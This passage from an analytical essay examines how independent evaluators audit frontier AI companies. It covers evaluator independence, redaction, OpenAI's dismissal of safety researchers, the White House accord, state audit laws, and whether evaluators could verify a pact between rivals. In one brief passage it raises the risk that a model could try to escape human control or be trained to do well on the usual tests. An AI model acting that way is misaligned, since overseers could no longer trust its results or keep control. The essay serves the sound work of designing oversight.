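3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect a few specified interests, such as security and intellectual property.
4. The company should not be able to retaliate, for example by suing evaluators or cutting off their funding after an unflattering result.
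5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess risk for the company, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories include people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who signed in a personal capacity. Their organisations would gain work and influence if every company followed this advice. Other signatories, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, have no obvious stake in selling or supplying evaluations. The advice also addresses the faults that made earlier audits unreliable.

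METR comes close to meeting the first condition, since donations fund it and companies supply only access and the use of their models. Accenture fails it because of its other business with Anthropic. Direct payment alone would not disqualify Accenture, since the letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings. That rule seems too lenient, because a client who dislikes a report can refuse to renew the contract even if payment was never conditional on the result. The fourth condition covers this case because it requires funding that would continue after unfavorable findings, which Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture does not obviously provide.

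Both companies partly meet the second condition by choosing several evaluators. Both also kept broader rights to redact than the letter allows. Anthropic's stated reason was to protect information that could help its competitors, which probably falls within the letter's exception for intellectual property. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

Anthropic comes much closer than OpenAI to meeting the fifth condition. Transluce's published terms don't cover retaliation. Transluce is a nonprofit that takes no money from OpenAI, so it has no fee to lose, but it could still lose its access to the models if OpenAI decides not to extend it.

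The letter offers AEF-1, a standard the Forum also publishes, as one example of how to make such conditions routine. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot. This would let readers compare evaluators' working conditions across companies, much as they might compare audit opinions. Such a standard makes restrictive agreements easier to recognise, although it cannot make a company grant access.

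### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Private conversations with staff help an evaluator only if the staff feel able to talk. On 9 October, a few weeks before signing its agreements with evaluators, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI spoke of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or with speaking out.

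The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the dispute concerns information that OpenAI regards as confidential. A company that lets evaluators in needs rules about what its staff may tell them. An employee who carelessly passed on trade secrets could do real damage and would make the company less willing to admit the next evaluator. But if the rules are unclear, or the penalty for a mistake is dismissal, employees have good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible, whatever OpenAI intended.

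METR continued to work with OpenAI after the dismissals. It published its study of the company's monitoring on 22 October, and OpenAI included METR among the four evaluators in November. The dismissals are more likely to discourage candour. In the nuclear industry, INPO's inspectors knew that Peach Bottom was badly run, but contract engineers working there revealed that operators slept on duty. Apollo's terms could make this kind of disclosure harder at OpenAI, because Apollo can publish what an employee tells its team only if the company confirms it or there is separate proof. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the pilot unacceptable.

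The company and the evaluator could partly remedy this by agreeing in writing on who may discuss what, and publishing the agreement. An employee could then show that a conversation was allowed. The company would also have to prove its case to a separate body, such as the board's safety committee, before punishing anyone for talking to an evaluator.

### An accord without an inspector

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (*What's In A Name?*, published by the law firm Arnold & Porter in November 2026, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Individual companies had already promised evaluation, but the accord made it a promise to the government.

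The accord originally left much of the timing open. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Under these dates, a company has to hire its auditor, and could agree on the scope of the work, a month before anyone has set the minimum standards that the auditor might check. At Rana Plaza, Loblaw chose both the auditor and the scope, which left out the building's structure. The AI companies could avoid that mistake by signing short contracts in December and revising them once the standards appear.

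The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not define who counts as independent. METR and Accenture might both qualify, although METR is funded by donations and Accenture has a large commercial relationship with the company it evaluates. Avani Desai, a critic of the accord, sells audits of this kind, so she has a commercial interest in how strict the definition becomes. Her interest does not invalidate the criticism, because the range of evaluators that companies have already chosen makes the gap clear.

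Despite its weaknesses, the accord brings in companies that had not accepted embedded evaluators on their own. In September, Meta's chief executive had opposed a coordinated slowdown, yet Meta was among the companies that agreed to hire an auditor. Companies may also take the deadlines seriously because the White House can pressure them in other ways, such as through export controls, though that pressure depends on what the president wants.

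#### Compulsory audits from 2028

Illinois has gone further than the federal government. In July 2026, its governor signed a law that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028. The most dangerous period could begin well before then, by Amodei's September 2026 estimate.

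New York and California require companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Such a fine would be less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue, so the publicity may well hurt the company more.

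Requiring audits by law does not settle who picks the auditor. Gujarat required audits for years, but they became reliable only after researchers began assigning the auditors and checking their work. Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. If developers do not control the ratings, this system would address the weakness in Anthropic's own arrangement with Accenture better than a promise of good behaviour could.

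Two nonprofits are working on the institutions such a system would need. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage, develops standards for auditing frontier developers. It has proposed grading audits by how much assurance they provide, with the highest grade reserved for checks strong enough to support an agreement between states. Fathom promotes laws under which a government would license private verification organisations to assess AI companies. Licensing would let the state remove a lenient auditor, but it would also raise the danger of a closed list of approved firms, which Gomez saw in the bond-rating agencies.

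### From one company's claims to a pact between rivals

Each of these arrangements starts with an evaluator asking whether a single developer's models are safe, whether its monitoring works, or whether it has described its own risks fairly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly. It warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings barely affect the company's decisions.

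Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a company may have trained its model to do well on the usual tests. She wants evaluators to behave more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy good methods, outside scientists could challenge the conclusions, and the public could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

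The two approaches can work together, because someone has to find out what is worth claiming before a company can make a precise claim. Apollo's four questions for OpenAI are a start. Redaction is the greater obstacle to Cotra's plan. METR, her employer, could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic.

Redaction is an even bigger problem for a pact between developers. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to limit their pace, OpenAI would want to know whether Anthropic was complying. But Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep useful information from other developers, so OpenAI would have to accept METR's verdict without seeing the evidence, as the parties to any confidential check must. OpenAI would accept that verdict more readily if METR had equal access to both companies and measured the same thing at each.

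Measurement is also not yet precise enough to verify a limit. METR's main statistical estimate was that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the two companies had agreed on a limit of 2 times the earlier rate, Anthropic could have been anywhere from 25% below the limit to 40% above it, and METR could not have said which side it was on. A verifier that accused a company only when the whole interval lay above the limit could not report a breach until the estimate reached about 2.5, assuming the interval grew in proportion to the estimate. A verifier that accused a company whenever the estimate passed 2 would falsely accuse a company exactly at the limit about half the time.

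The study took 85 days from METR's arrival to publication. In the earlier example of two countries agreeing to a speed limit, a cheat who was six months behind caught up in three months, so a report on this timetable would arrive just before the cheat caught up. A verifier that stayed on site could report faster. It might also do better with a limit on something easier to count, such as the computing power used in a training run, although a company that found more efficient methods could then speed up without breaking the rule.

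A pact's verifier would also have to cover every party and look for undeclared projects. The accord requires each company to find its own auditor, and those auditors may use different methods and report on different things. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but in autumn 2026 it was measuring the pace of research at one and misbehaviour in a training run at the other. Those results could not have shown either company that its rival was holding back.

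The closest thing to a check across several companies came before any of the September promises. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot in which four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR assess the danger from AI agents in use inside their companies, with the same questions for each. Each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR said that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company held back further information important to the report's conclusions. The companies had not promised each other anything, so METR had no agreement to verify. Neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer took part.
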